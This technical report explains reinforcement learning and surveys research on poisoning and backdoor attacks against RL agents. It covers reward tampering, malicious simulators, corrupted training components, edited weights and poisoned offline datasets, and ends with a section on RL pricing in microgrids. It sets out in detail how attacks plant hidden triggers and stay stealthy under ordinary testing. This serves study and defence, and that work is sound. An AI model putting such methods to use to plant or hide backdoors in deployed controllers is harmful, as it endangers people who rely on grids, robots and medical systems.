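# Reinforcement learning in energy, healthcare, emergency services and cyber defence: deployments and the risk of poisoning and backdoors

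## What reinforcement learning is, and three ways to attack it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to maximise its total score over time. The mathematics goes back to the operations research of the 1950s, but most people first heard of RL through games, especially when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Researchers have since proposed or tested RL for setting electricity prices, running batteries, dosing insulin, positioning ambulances and defending computer networks, where mistakes can do more harm. Someone who tampers with what the software learns from can teach it the wrong behaviour, and engineers may not detect this when they test the result.

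### Heating a house as a decision problem

A heat pump controller might set how much heat to send into a house every fifteen minutes. Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$.

The states $S$ are the situations the house can be in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) describes a state by the last few indoor temperatures and the current outdoor one. The actions $A$ are the choices open to the controller, here a heating power between zero and the maximum. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the house passes to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; it covers the physics of walls and radiators and also the weather, over which the controller has no power. The reward $r$ scores each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1,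 shrinks rewards that arrive later. For the reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (2022) uses a single line:

$$r_t = -(\beta \cdot \text{electricity used}_t + \text{comfort deviation}_t)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily discomfort counts relative to electricity use. With $\beta = 1$, a step that uses 2 units of electricity and leaves the room half a degree too cold scores −2.5, and nothing else about the household affects the score. In their review of building controls, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent (the trained decision-maker) maximises the reward exactly as written. Designers therefore have to choose $\beta$ carefully, and anyone else who can alter the reward can change what the agent tries to achieve.

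"Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the history. In a real house this is only roughly true, because the walls store heat that no sensor measures. Designers compensate by adding past readings, the time of day and weather forecasts to the agent's inputs. Strictly speaking, the agent works from observations, which are partial and sometimes wrong reports of the state. An attacker who falsifies a temperature reading changes the observation without changing the state of the house.

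A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Running it produces a trajectory, the record of observations, actions and rewards from one run. The return is the discounted total of the rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifteen-minute steps, a reward one hour away keeps 96% of its weight and a reward one day away about 38%. Later rewards therefore count enough to justify using electricity at five in the morning so that a house is warm at seven. An agent that maximised only the next reward would never do this. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

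Many methods learn by improving an estimate of $Q$. After each step the agent applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The bracket holds the surprise: the reward that came, plus the best the agent now expects from the next state, minus what it had expected before. Other methods adjust the policy directly, towards actions that high returns followed. Deep RL uses a neural network to represent the policy or the value estimates, since a house (let alone a power grid) has far too many states to list in a table. The update rule also shows why tampering with rewards travels. A false reward in one state raises the estimate there, the raised estimate then enters the bracket for every state that leads to it, and so on backwards.

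### Where the experience comes from

In online training, the agent repeatedly acts in the real environment with its latest policy, records what follows and updates the policy. Many methods also keep old transitions in a replay buffer and go on learning from them. A heating agent that learned this way would spend its early weeks trying out bad settings on the household. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the need to keep interacting one of the biggest obstacles to the wide adoption of RL, because collecting experience is expensive in some fields, dangerous in others, and both in healthcare.

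Building agents therefore usually train in a simulator, a program that takes an action and returns the next state. Training is faster there and mistakes don't leave anyone cold, but the agent learns to control the simulated building, which may differ from the real one. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained on a simplified thermal model calibrated with measurements from a real building. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an idealised model-based controller but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The two comparisons have different baselines, so we can't use them to work out how much performance the agent lost outside the simulator. Practitioners often use simulators that others wrote or train on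 rented cloud machines, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets outsiders influence what the agent learns.

In offline RL, the agent does not act until training is over. It learns from a fixed set of records, each containing a state, the action a person or system took, the reward and the next state. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015) applies this method to the same everyday task, estimating $Q$ from a stored batch of past observations. Offline RL is weak where the records have gaps. If the old thermostat never let the house fall below 18 degrees, the data contain nothing about a house at 15, and the network's estimate there may be badly wrong, with no later experience to correct it. Many people also handle the records. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors in offline RL, points out that anyone who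 can alter a dataset and publish it can attack the agents that others train on it, without access to the environment.

### Poisoning, backdoors and run-time attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and for predictive systems it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Privacy attacks extract information, while poisoning and evasion (which this report calls run-time attacks) change what a system does. Backdoors need separate treatment because they usually begin like poisoning and end rather like a run-time attack.

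Poisoning takes place before or during training. The attacker must be able to change the stored records, the rewards or the environment (real or simulated) that the agent learns from. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys poisoning, mostly of image classifiers, and distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that make it fail on chosen inputs. General degradation is easier to notice. For example, a poisoned thermostat would leave the house cold or the energy bill high, and the occupants would complain. *Angel or Demon* (2026) notes that corrupting a sequence of decisions is harder than corrupting a single one, because the attacker has to distort a long-term objective and not just one answer.

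A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the agent observes a chosen trigger. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write the triggered observation as

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, the mask $m$ marks which entries to replace, and $\Delta$ holds the replacement values. Suppose a thermostat observes the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour. The mask $(0, 1, 0)$ with the value 37.7 overwrites the outdoor reading and leaves the other two alone. Triggers can also be a sequence of observations over time or, where agents compete, a particular series of moves by an opponent, as the examples in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) show.

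Poisoning is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but not the only one. Vyas and colleagues planted one through a corrupted software component and another by editing a trained network's weights without access to its training data. An agent may therefore have a backdoor even if its training records are clean. With any of these methods, the attacker needs one opportunity to plant the behaviour and a way to expose the agent to the trigger later. This later step can require very little access. For example, a person who cannot touch a sensor's software may still be able to warm the sensor.

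A run-time attack alters what the trained agent observes during operation, without changing its training or weights. It works because small changes to a neural network's input can produce large changes in its output. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this sensitivity mainly to the networks' strong dependence on local gradients. To find an effective change, an attacker typically needs the policy itself or a substitute model that behaves like it, and then needs access to the observations throughout the attack. In another variant, an opponent in a shared environment behaves in ways the agent never learned to handle. This requires no tampering with sensors, and the agent's observations remain accurate.

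### The two aims of a backdoor, and how researchers measure them

The attacker wants the agent to take a target action whenever it observes the trigger, and to do its job normally the rest of the time. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states both aims formally. Let $\delta(s)$ be state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the target action, $\pi^+$ the backdoored policy, and $\pi$ a clean policy that the same algorithm learned from the untampered task $M$. Attack success means

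$$\max_{\pi^+} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))$$

so the probability of the target action, averaged over all triggered states, should be as high as possible, whatever the consequences in any one of them. Stealth means

$$\min_{\pi^+} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left| V^M_{\pi^+}(s) - V^M_{\pi}(s) \right|$$

so the value of the backdoored policy should match that of the clean one in every normal state. The second formula contains the very quantity that a developer checks before accepting an agent.

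The aims sometimes conflict, but they don't have to. Rathbun and colleagues, like earlier researchers, require that no triggered state is also a normal state, so a network can learn a separate response to each. Some attackers would not need the agent to take a specific action. *BAFFLE* studies backdoors meant only to make the agent perform badly when the trigger appears.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered situations in which the agent takes the target action. Where actions are continuous, such as a heating power or a dose, no agent will hit the target exactly, so Rathbun and colleagues count any action within a fixed distance of it. The success rate means little without the agent's return on the untriggered task. In their simulation of a robot crossing an intersection, an older attack that they adapted for comparison reached a success rate of 99.8%, but the robot's average return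 without the trigger fell by a third, from 238.4 to 158.6. Any competent test would catch a loss that large.

The success rate also does not measure harm. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a ventilation controller in which fixed logic overrides any action by the agent that would push indoor carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. A backdoor in that agent could have a 100% success rate while carbon dioxide stayed within the limit, provided the attacker had not also compromised the logic.

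The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or records that the attacker alters. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports successful backdoors at rates below 0.05%, or fewer than 500 steps in a million. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), which studies agents in two-player contests, a higher rate made the attack more harmful but less stealthy. Comparisons between papers need care because Rathbun and colleagues define the rate as the share of states in which the trigger appears, and their method also disturbs some other steps. The poisoning rate is zero for a backdoor written directly into the finished weights.

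### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers usually test an agent under normal conditions and deploy it if the return is good. Suppose a trigger turns up by chance once in a million observations. The probability that a test of 10,000 steps meets it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. For the heat pump, 10,000 steps is 104 days of testing. A 95% chance of meeting the trigger would take about three million steps, which is 85 years. (The sum treats observations as independent. Real readings come in runs, and for the same overall frequency that makes a long test somewhat more likely to miss the trigger altogether.)

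A simulator can run three million steps quickly, but this helps only if the simulator produces the trigger. The attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the test will never produce it, however long it runs.

Even if the trigger does appear during testing, the agent might take only one strange action in 10,000. If the penalty for that action is a hundred times that for an ordinary step, the total penalty rises by about 1%, too little to notice against the usual variation between runs. On Hopper, a standard simulated one-legged robot, Rathbun and colleagues report an average return of 2,085 for clean agents, with a standard deviation of 287. Their backdoored agents averaged 2,322, so a buyer choosing by average return would have picked the backdoored ones.

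### Deployment stages and grades of evidence

How much any of this matters depends on what the agent controls, and published work on RL ranges from toy models to working equipment. Four deployment stages separate the cases:

1. Simulation: the agent has controlled only a model of the system.
2. Replay on real records: researchers run the agent over data from a real system and compare its choices with what happened. Its choices change nothing, so the records cannot show how the system would have answered an action that nobody took.
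3. Supervised trial: the agent controls the real system for a limited time, while people watch and can take over.
4. Routine use: the agent is part of normal operation.

The stage describes how far the agent has got, regardless of what it trained on. An agent trained in a simulator may go through replay, and one trained on records may never have been tried on anything else. The two-month cooling trial is at the third stage, which is further than most such work gets. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of RL in building control had reached a real building.

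In this report, an attack is "shown on a system of that kind" if somebody has carried it out against an agent that does the same job, even if only in simulation. Otherwise it is "shown only elsewhere". Rathbun and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari games, agents that move simulated robots, and agents that steer two real robots, so for systems that manage insulin or ambulances, their attacks are "shown only elsewhere". Their results are still relevant because the learning algorithms they attacked are general-purpose, and people also use them to control buildings. But the results do not show whether an attacker could get a trigger into a glucose reading or an emergency call, or what other safeguards stand between the agent's action and the patient.

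## How a backdoor gets into a trained agent

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points, each requiring very different access. Some attacks need a program running on the developer's training machine, while others only need the developer to download a compromised simulator, dataset or model file. Researchers have tested these attacks almost entirely on video games, driving and robots. The exceptions are a simulated Bitcoin-trading task and a simulated computer network.

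### Changing the rewards

TrojDRL, from 2019, was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep RL. The attacker follows training step by step and adds the trigger to a small share of the agent's observations. At those steps, the attacker also sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 otherwise. The attack worked well in Atari games and became the usual baseline for later attacks.

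However, a fixed reward doesn't depend on what happens next. Suppose a car is approaching a junction and the target action is to accelerate. Braking leads to future rewards worth 10, while accelerating leads to a crash and no future reward. Without discounting, braking is worth −1 + 10 = 9 under TrojDRL and accelerating is worth 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent still brakes. A large enough bonus would make the agent accelerate, but it can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. *SleeperNets* gives a small example with a fast and a slow path to the same goal, in which fixed bonuses give the slow path a higher total reward.

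The SleeperNets attack waits until an episode (one complete run of the task) has finished, then edits the record before the agent learns from it. By that time the attacker can see which rewards followed each step and can cancel them out. In a triggered state, the new reward is

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, which the attacker estimates from the rest of the episode. When the agent works out what the step was worth, it adds $\gamma V(s')$ for the future as usual. The two terms cancel and only the 1 or the 0 remains. At the junction, accelerating is now worth 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 and braking is worth 0 − 10 + 10 = 0, so the crash no longer counts. A second correction, to the reward of the step before, stops the false value from spreading backwards into normal states.

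SleeperNets had a 100% success rate on all six tasks tested, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. A version of TrojDRL reached 57.2% on a highway-merging task and 73.0% on a car-racing game, where the agent also lost almost three-quarters of its return. SleeperNets worked so early in training that the researchers could stop poisoning whenever the success rate was 100%. This lowered the poisoning rate to 0.001% on the game Breakout.

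The weakness of SleeperNets is the size of its false rewards. In the game Qbert, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, but *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values as high as +6 and as low as −5. A simple check for rewards outside the natural range would expose both attacks. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the false reward even when nobody is checking for an attack.

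Clipping rewards can make these attacks fail completely. For example, one action might earn a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99, but clipping limits the attacker to offering at most 1 for the target action. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often during training, as some versions of TrojDRL do, doesn't help, because the agent only gets more experience of a bad outcome.

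The "inception" attack, Q-Incept, gets around this by falsifying the stored action. After an episode, it looks for steps where the agent's action turned out well. At these steps, it adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces the action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest it has seen so far. In the record, the target action is now followed by the good results of a different action. In the example, the target action appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, compared with 99 for the action that actually earned the rewards. Q-Incept also adds the trigger to some steps that turned out badly and gives them the lowest normal reward, so that other actions look worse when the trigger is present.

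With rewards held within their normal range, Q-Incept reached a 100% success rate on four Atari games and a simulated robot car while altering at most 0.3% of steps. Under the same limits, SleeperNets fell to 55.6% on Qbert and zero on Frogger. Q-Incept also reached 93.2% in a simulated network-defence task, but only 61.6% in highway merging, even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the steps. Rewards in the merging task are never negative, so the attacker cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. The design of a task may therefore give some unintended protection.

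All three attacks require the attacker to break into the machine where training takes place. *SleeperNets* treats editing finished episodes as no more demanding than TrojDRL's step-by-step changes. In their later work on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues consider it more demanding, since it often means installing malware that can reach the machine's memory. An intruder with that much access to a hospital or grid operator would probably have simpler ways to do damage.

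### A simulator that makes disobedience costly

Daze needs no access to the developer's machine. The attacker writes a simulator, hides the attack inside it and lets other people train agents on it. With common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, the developer's code calculates the reward, so a malicious simulator of this kind can neither change the rewards nor observe them. Every earlier backdoor attack needed to do at least one of the two. Daze instead relies on the fact that acting at random goes badly in nearly any task worth training an agent on.

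The simulator usually works properly, but occasionally (on 1% of steps in the robot tests) it adds the trigger to the state it returns and then checks the agent's next action.

- If the agent takes the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and does not carry out the action. The agent chooses again, and training goes on as if nothing had happened.
- If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and makes random moves instead. It marks the states during this spell with a second pattern, and Rathbun and colleagues call them "dazed" states. Control then returns to the agent.

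Suppose that an agent in control can expect a return of 10 from a certain state, but only 4 if its next few moves are random. When the trigger appears, the target action is worth 10 and every other action is worth 4. If the agent takes the target action with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$10p + 4(1 - p) = 4 + 6p$$

which is 5.2 at $p = 0.2$, 9.4 at $p = 0.9$ and 10 at $p = 1$. Each rise in $p$ brings a higher return, so an ordinary learning algorithm pushes $p$ towards 1. The rewards are all genuine. The agent scores less during the random spell because it really does perform worse.

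The agent never learns what the target action does. Accelerating when the trigger appears has no effect in the simulator, so it seems harmless, no matter how dangerous it would be on a road. Once the agent controls a real machine, nothing intercepts the action, and the machine accelerates.

The proof that Daze works rests on one assumption about the task. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ "reasonable" if, in every state $s$,

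$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U(A)} \left[ Q_\pi(s, a') \right]$$

The right-hand side is the average value of choosing the next action uniformly at random and following $\pi$ afterwards. The assumption is that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better in every state, so the best policy never includes a random choice. Under this assumption, the paper proves that any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. It also proves that such a policy is optimal for the original task, because an agent that always takes the target action there never enters a random spell.

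The assumption can fail in real tasks. If two routes to a destination are equally long, for example, choosing between them at random doesn't lower the return. Rathbun and colleagues reply that the random spell will usually continue into states where random moves do lower it, and that Daze worked in their experiments even though nobody had checked that the assumption held. Still, the attack depends on how much random moves lower the return. If they were also worth 10 in the example, the expected return would be 10 whatever the value of $p$, and the agent would learn nothing about the trigger. A heated house is closer to this case than a walking robot is, since a few random heating settings barely change the temperature. Rathbun and colleagues did not test any system that slow, so it is unclear how well Daze would work on building or battery controls.

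Most of their tests used agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. On three simulated MuJoCo robots, Daze's success rates were 92.4% (Half Cheetah), 94.1% (Hopper) and 98.5% (Reacher). The target action made the robot fall over or stop. Without the trigger, Half Cheetah's return was 6% below a clean agent's, and the other two showed no loss. However, the trigger in the robot tests was an extra number attached to the observation, about as clear a signal as an agent could receive. On four Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, present in 0.3% of steps, and success rates ranged from 97.6% to 99.9%. SleeperNets and Q-Incept did about as well on those games, but with full access to the rewards.

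The poisoning rate excludes the random steps, which made up another 0.3% of training on Hopper and 2.0% on Half Cheetah. Longer random spells worked better. With the trigger in 1% of Hopper's steps, the success rate was 40% with the shortest spells and 96% with the longest. Showing the trigger more often did not help. Combining the longest spells with a 2% poisoning rate cut the agent's normal return by about a third.

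Daze also worked with other learning algorithms, though less consistently. With TD3, it reached at least 99.5% on all three MuJoCo robots. (The paper reports exactly the same clean return on Hopper for TD3 and PPO, which looks like a copying error and makes that comparison of returns unreliable.) With DQN, an older method that learns $Q$ values, it reached 74.1% on Breakout at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 90.1% at 1%.

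Rathbun and colleagues then moved two poisoned agents onto real robots. One, a small wheeled robot, had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection. The other, a larger robot, had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both steered by depth camera, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. The researchers had trained the agents in simulated rooms almost identical to the real ones, varying the size and position of the plus sign so that the agents would recognise it under different conditions. In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% and 93.2% of the time, and the agents kept 95% and 89% of the clean return.

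On the real robots, the first agent crossed safely without the foam but drove into the other robot when the foam was there. The second delivered the ball without the foam, but when the foam was there it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe that this is the first RL backdoor to cause harmful behaviour in a physical robot. Their evidence is videos and speed records from two runs of each task, which show that a backdoor can still work after the move from simulator to hardware but don't give a success rate on hardware.

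### Corrupted components and edited weights

Training software consists largely of components that other people wrote, such as the rollout buffer, which stores the agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. Developers rarely read the buffer's code. TrojanentRL, one of two attacks by Vyas and colleagues, replaces the buffer with a malicious version that detects the trigger and alters the experience passing through it, including the rewards. Retraining the agent from scratch doesn't remove the backdoor, because the same buffer puts it back. To show that attacks through components happen, Vyas and colleagues cite an incident that didn't involve RL, in which a malicious package called torchtriton reached people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

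Their other attack, InfrectroRL, edits a copy of the trained network, which takes minutes of computing. The attacker turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch. The first neuron is changed to respond only to the region of the observation that holds the trigger, and the neurons in later layers amplify its signal until the target action outweighs all the others. Without the trigger, the switch stays off and the network behaves as if these neurons were missing. Normal performance therefore drops by an amount that depends on how much these neurons contributed before the edit. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on this drop for a network with one hidden layer. The attacker still has to get the edited file to a victim, for example through a public model repository.

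Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. "Return kept" is the poisoned agent's performance without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean agent's.

| Game | TrojanentRL success rate | TrojanentRL return kept | InfrectroRL success rate | InfrectroRL return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qbert | 31.3% | 89.5% | 100% | 85.2% |
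| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 96.7% | 75.8% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 94.4% |

TrojanentRL has a low success rate on three of the games, but it could still do serious damage there. In Space Invaders, the agent took the target action in less than a quarter of triggered situations, yet its score fell by 78% when the trigger was present. On Seaquest, the attacker's problem is instead that the agent lost a quarter of its normal score, which a buyer might well notice.

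Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Vyas and colleagues measured 26.9% for TrojDRL on Breakout, whereas *SleeperNets* reports 99.8%. The two groups used different versions of the attack and different training arrangements. A figure from either paper is therefore a poor guide to results with a different agent, let alone a different kind of task.

### Poisoned datasets

Poisoning the stored records used in offline RL may fail because of how the agent learns from them. Such records have gaps, so many offline algorithms are designed to be conservative and lower the estimated value of any action that the data do not support. If an attacker adds records of a bizarre action with a high reward, such an algorithm lowers that action's estimated value, and the agent may never choose it.

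Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack that avoids this. They first train their own value network on the clean data and use it to find the records with the largest surprise, meaning the bracketed term in the update rule for $Q$. Altering these records has the greatest effect because they change the agent's estimates most. For the trigger, they set one reading to its 95th percentile and leave the related readings unchanged. In heating records, this might pair a mild outdoor temperature with radiators running at full power. The two values rarely occur together, but each is normal on its own, so a range check would pass them.

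The false action also has to stay close to the data to avoid the conservative penalty. The attack therefore shifts the recorded action slightly, in a direction that lowers the value network's estimate, and attaches a high reward. The small shift also limits the harm, because the agent learns behaviour only moderately different from what people or machines had already done.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, against three conservative algorithms. After altering 5% of the records, they report high attack success rates and normal performance when the trigger is absent. That is 50,000 records in a million, far more than SleeperNets needed in online training. A trigger made from ordinary values could also occur naturally and set off the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to.

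### When the attacker controls only part of what the agent observes

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can put the agent into the exact triggered state it learned. This is often impossible on a real machine. For example, someone who warms a thermostat's sensor controls that reading, but not the outdoor temperature or the time of day. Huang, Ye and colleagues studied this problem in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), using a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera and a laser range-finder. Their trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The camera can see the patch, but the laser readings depend on the robot's position, so the full observation differs each time the patch appears.

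The attack by Huang and colleagues trains the agent on many versions of the patch instead of one. An image generator produces the variations, and changes to size and brightness imitate real viewing conditions. The attack poisons only the 5% of training steps that most influence the policy. Huang and colleagues trained the agents in simulation with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, and then ran them on the real robot. They compared their method with three earlier ones, including BadRL, which also concentrates on influential steps.

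| Attack | Success rate (PPO) | Goal reached without trigger (PPO) | Success rate (TRPO) | Goal reached without trigger (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

SleeperNets had a 100% success rate on six simulated tasks when its developers tested it. In this study, a different group ran it on a real robot with a trigger that covered only part of the observation, and it usually failed. This is a good reason to treat success rates from simulation as upper estimates for physical systems. The result is less reassuring if the attacker plans for the problem, as the last row of the table shows.

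Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the varied patches, because replacing them with a single fixed patch cut the success rate on PPO from 83.5% to 43.4%. They explain this by the changing laser readings, but the robot's view of the patch also changed from run to run, and their comparison cannot separate the two causes. They describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training data, but their algorithm also adjusts the policy directly towards the target action, which requires control of the training program.

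### When reward poisoning has to fail

The proofs behind SleeperNets and Q-Incept give conditions under which an attack succeeds, while *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when an attack cannot succeed. The attacker in this paper uses no trigger and wants the agent to follow a complete target policy. The attack counts as feasible if the agent follows that policy in nearly all training episodes while the combined size of the attacker's reward changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

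They study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features of the state and action, and give an exact test for whether an attack can succeed with little tampering. The test searches for a false reward function under which the target action beats every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$ in every state that the target policy visits. The false function must leave the reward for the target action unchanged, and its parameters must stay within a fixed size. If the largest possible $\epsilon$ is above zero, such an attack exists, because the attacker alters rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy, and a competent learner does this less and less often. If the largest $\epsilon$ is zero or negative, no such attack works against every competent learner, and even a standard algorithm with no special defences can resist.

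A choice between two heating settings shows how an attack can be impossible unless the attacker falsifies rewards throughout training. Suppose that on a cold day the reward is 0.8 times the power, so low power (0.5) earns 0.4 and high power (1) earns 0.8. The attacker wants the agent to choose low power. To avoid falsifying rewards when it does, the attacker must leave the reward for low power at 0.4. But the learner assumes that one multiplier applies to both settings, and a reward of 0.4 at half power implies a multiplier of 0.8. The learner therefore still values high power at 0.8, and low power's margin over high power, $\epsilon$, is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If the learner instead keeps a separate estimate for each setting, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for high power, and low power wins by 0.4.

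An agent's vulnerability to this kind of poisoning therefore depends partly on how its task links rewards to one another, as well as on how carefully someone wrote the learning algorithm. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that the test also distinguished vulnerable tasks from resistant ones when they approximated deep RL benchmarks as linear MDPs, but that it may not guarantee anything about the original, non-linear environments.

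The result offers limited protection against backdoors, because a network that responds separately to triggered states is much like the learner with separate estimates. The theory does not cover Daze, because Daze does not change the reward function.

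## Setting electricity prices in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small group of buildings that trade electricity with one another as well as with the main grid. Some of the buildings have solar panels or batteries, and their owners are called prosumers because they both produce and consume power. An aggregator buys power from buildings with a surplus, sells it to buildings that need more, and sets both prices. Researchers have proposed using RL agents to set these prices, and have shown in simulation that a few dishonest participants can corrupt what such an agent learns.

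Prices can move demand from one hour to another, which engineers call demand response. Solar output peaks around midday, while people often use the most power in the evening. If power is cheap at noon and expensive in the evening, prosumers have a reason to charge their batteries at noon and use the stored energy later.

### What the agent observes, chooses and earns

Jang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Hypernetworks for Privacy Preservation in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulator called MicrogridLearn, in which the agent sets prices once a day. It observes five lists of 24 hourly values: the utility's buying prices, the utility's selling prices, the solar forecast, and the energy that prosumers bought and sold the day before. It then announces 48 prices of its own, one for buying and one for selling in each hour. The reward is the aggregator's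 profit:

$$r = \sum_{h=1}^{24} \left( p^{\text{sell}}_h E^{\text{sell}}_h - p^{\text{buy}}_h E^{\text{buy}}_h \right)$$

Here $E^{\text{sell}}_h$ is the energy the aggregator sells to prosumers in hour $h$, $E^{\text{buy}}_h$ is the energy it buys from them, and each $p$ is the matching price. The aggregator generates no power, so it also has to sell any surplus to the utility and buy any shortfall from it. The formula leaves out the gain or loss on these trades.

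Suppose the utility sells power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and buys it at 5. The aggregator offers to sell at 15 and buy at 10, which is a better deal for everyone in the microgrid. If prosumers sell the aggregator 10 kWh and buy 10 kWh, the aggregator earns 50 cents. But if they sell it 10 kWh and buy only 4, it pays out $1.00, collects 60 cents from the buyers and 30 cents from the utility, and loses 10 cents. To make money, the agent has to learn how customers respond to prices.

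The simulated customers are office buildings with a year of historical consumption data. Each building takes the better of the aggregator's and the utility's prices in every hour, and schedules its battery to maximise its own profit. The option of using the utility's prices limits how much a badly trained agent can overcharge the buildings.

In earlier pricing methods, the aggregator and the buildings bargain until they agree on a price, so each building must forecast its own demand. By Jang and colleagues' count, ten microgrids of ten buildings would need 100 forecasting models under this approach, but only ten pricing agents with RL. *Pricing in Prosumer Aggregations using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier study of such an agent, makes the same argument for RL. In *Energy Pricing in P2P Energy Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Avila, Hardan and colleagues (2022) trained an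 agent to maximise the profit of all participants in the microgrid, including ordinary consumers and a shared battery, rather than the aggregator's alone.

### Still in simulation

RL pricing is at the first deployment stage. The 2021 study used numerical case studies, Avila and colleagues used a microgrid dataset, and Jang and colleagues simulated how their office buildings would respond to prices. Replaying real records would add little, because those records contain no responses to the agent's prices.

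The closest thing to a field trial is an office game proposed by Spangher and Spanos in *Prospective Experiment for Reinforcement Learning on Demand Response*, in which workers would spend points on energy and an RL agent would set the hourly price. A Berkeley dissertation, *Developing and Deploying Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Techniques with Applications in Energy Systems*, also presents the RL experiment as future work. Two earlier experiments in the same office compared ways of displaying energy use and measured how long energy savings lasted. Other energy applications have similar trouble moving beyond simulation. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) find that most studies in their field remain limited to simulation.

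Simpler kinds of learned pricing are closer to routine use. *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri, 2021) reports that some utilities and aggregators had started to use AI to learn customers' habits and decide how much to pay them for cutting consumption. In 2018, US utilities used demand response for about 4.5% of peak load capacity.

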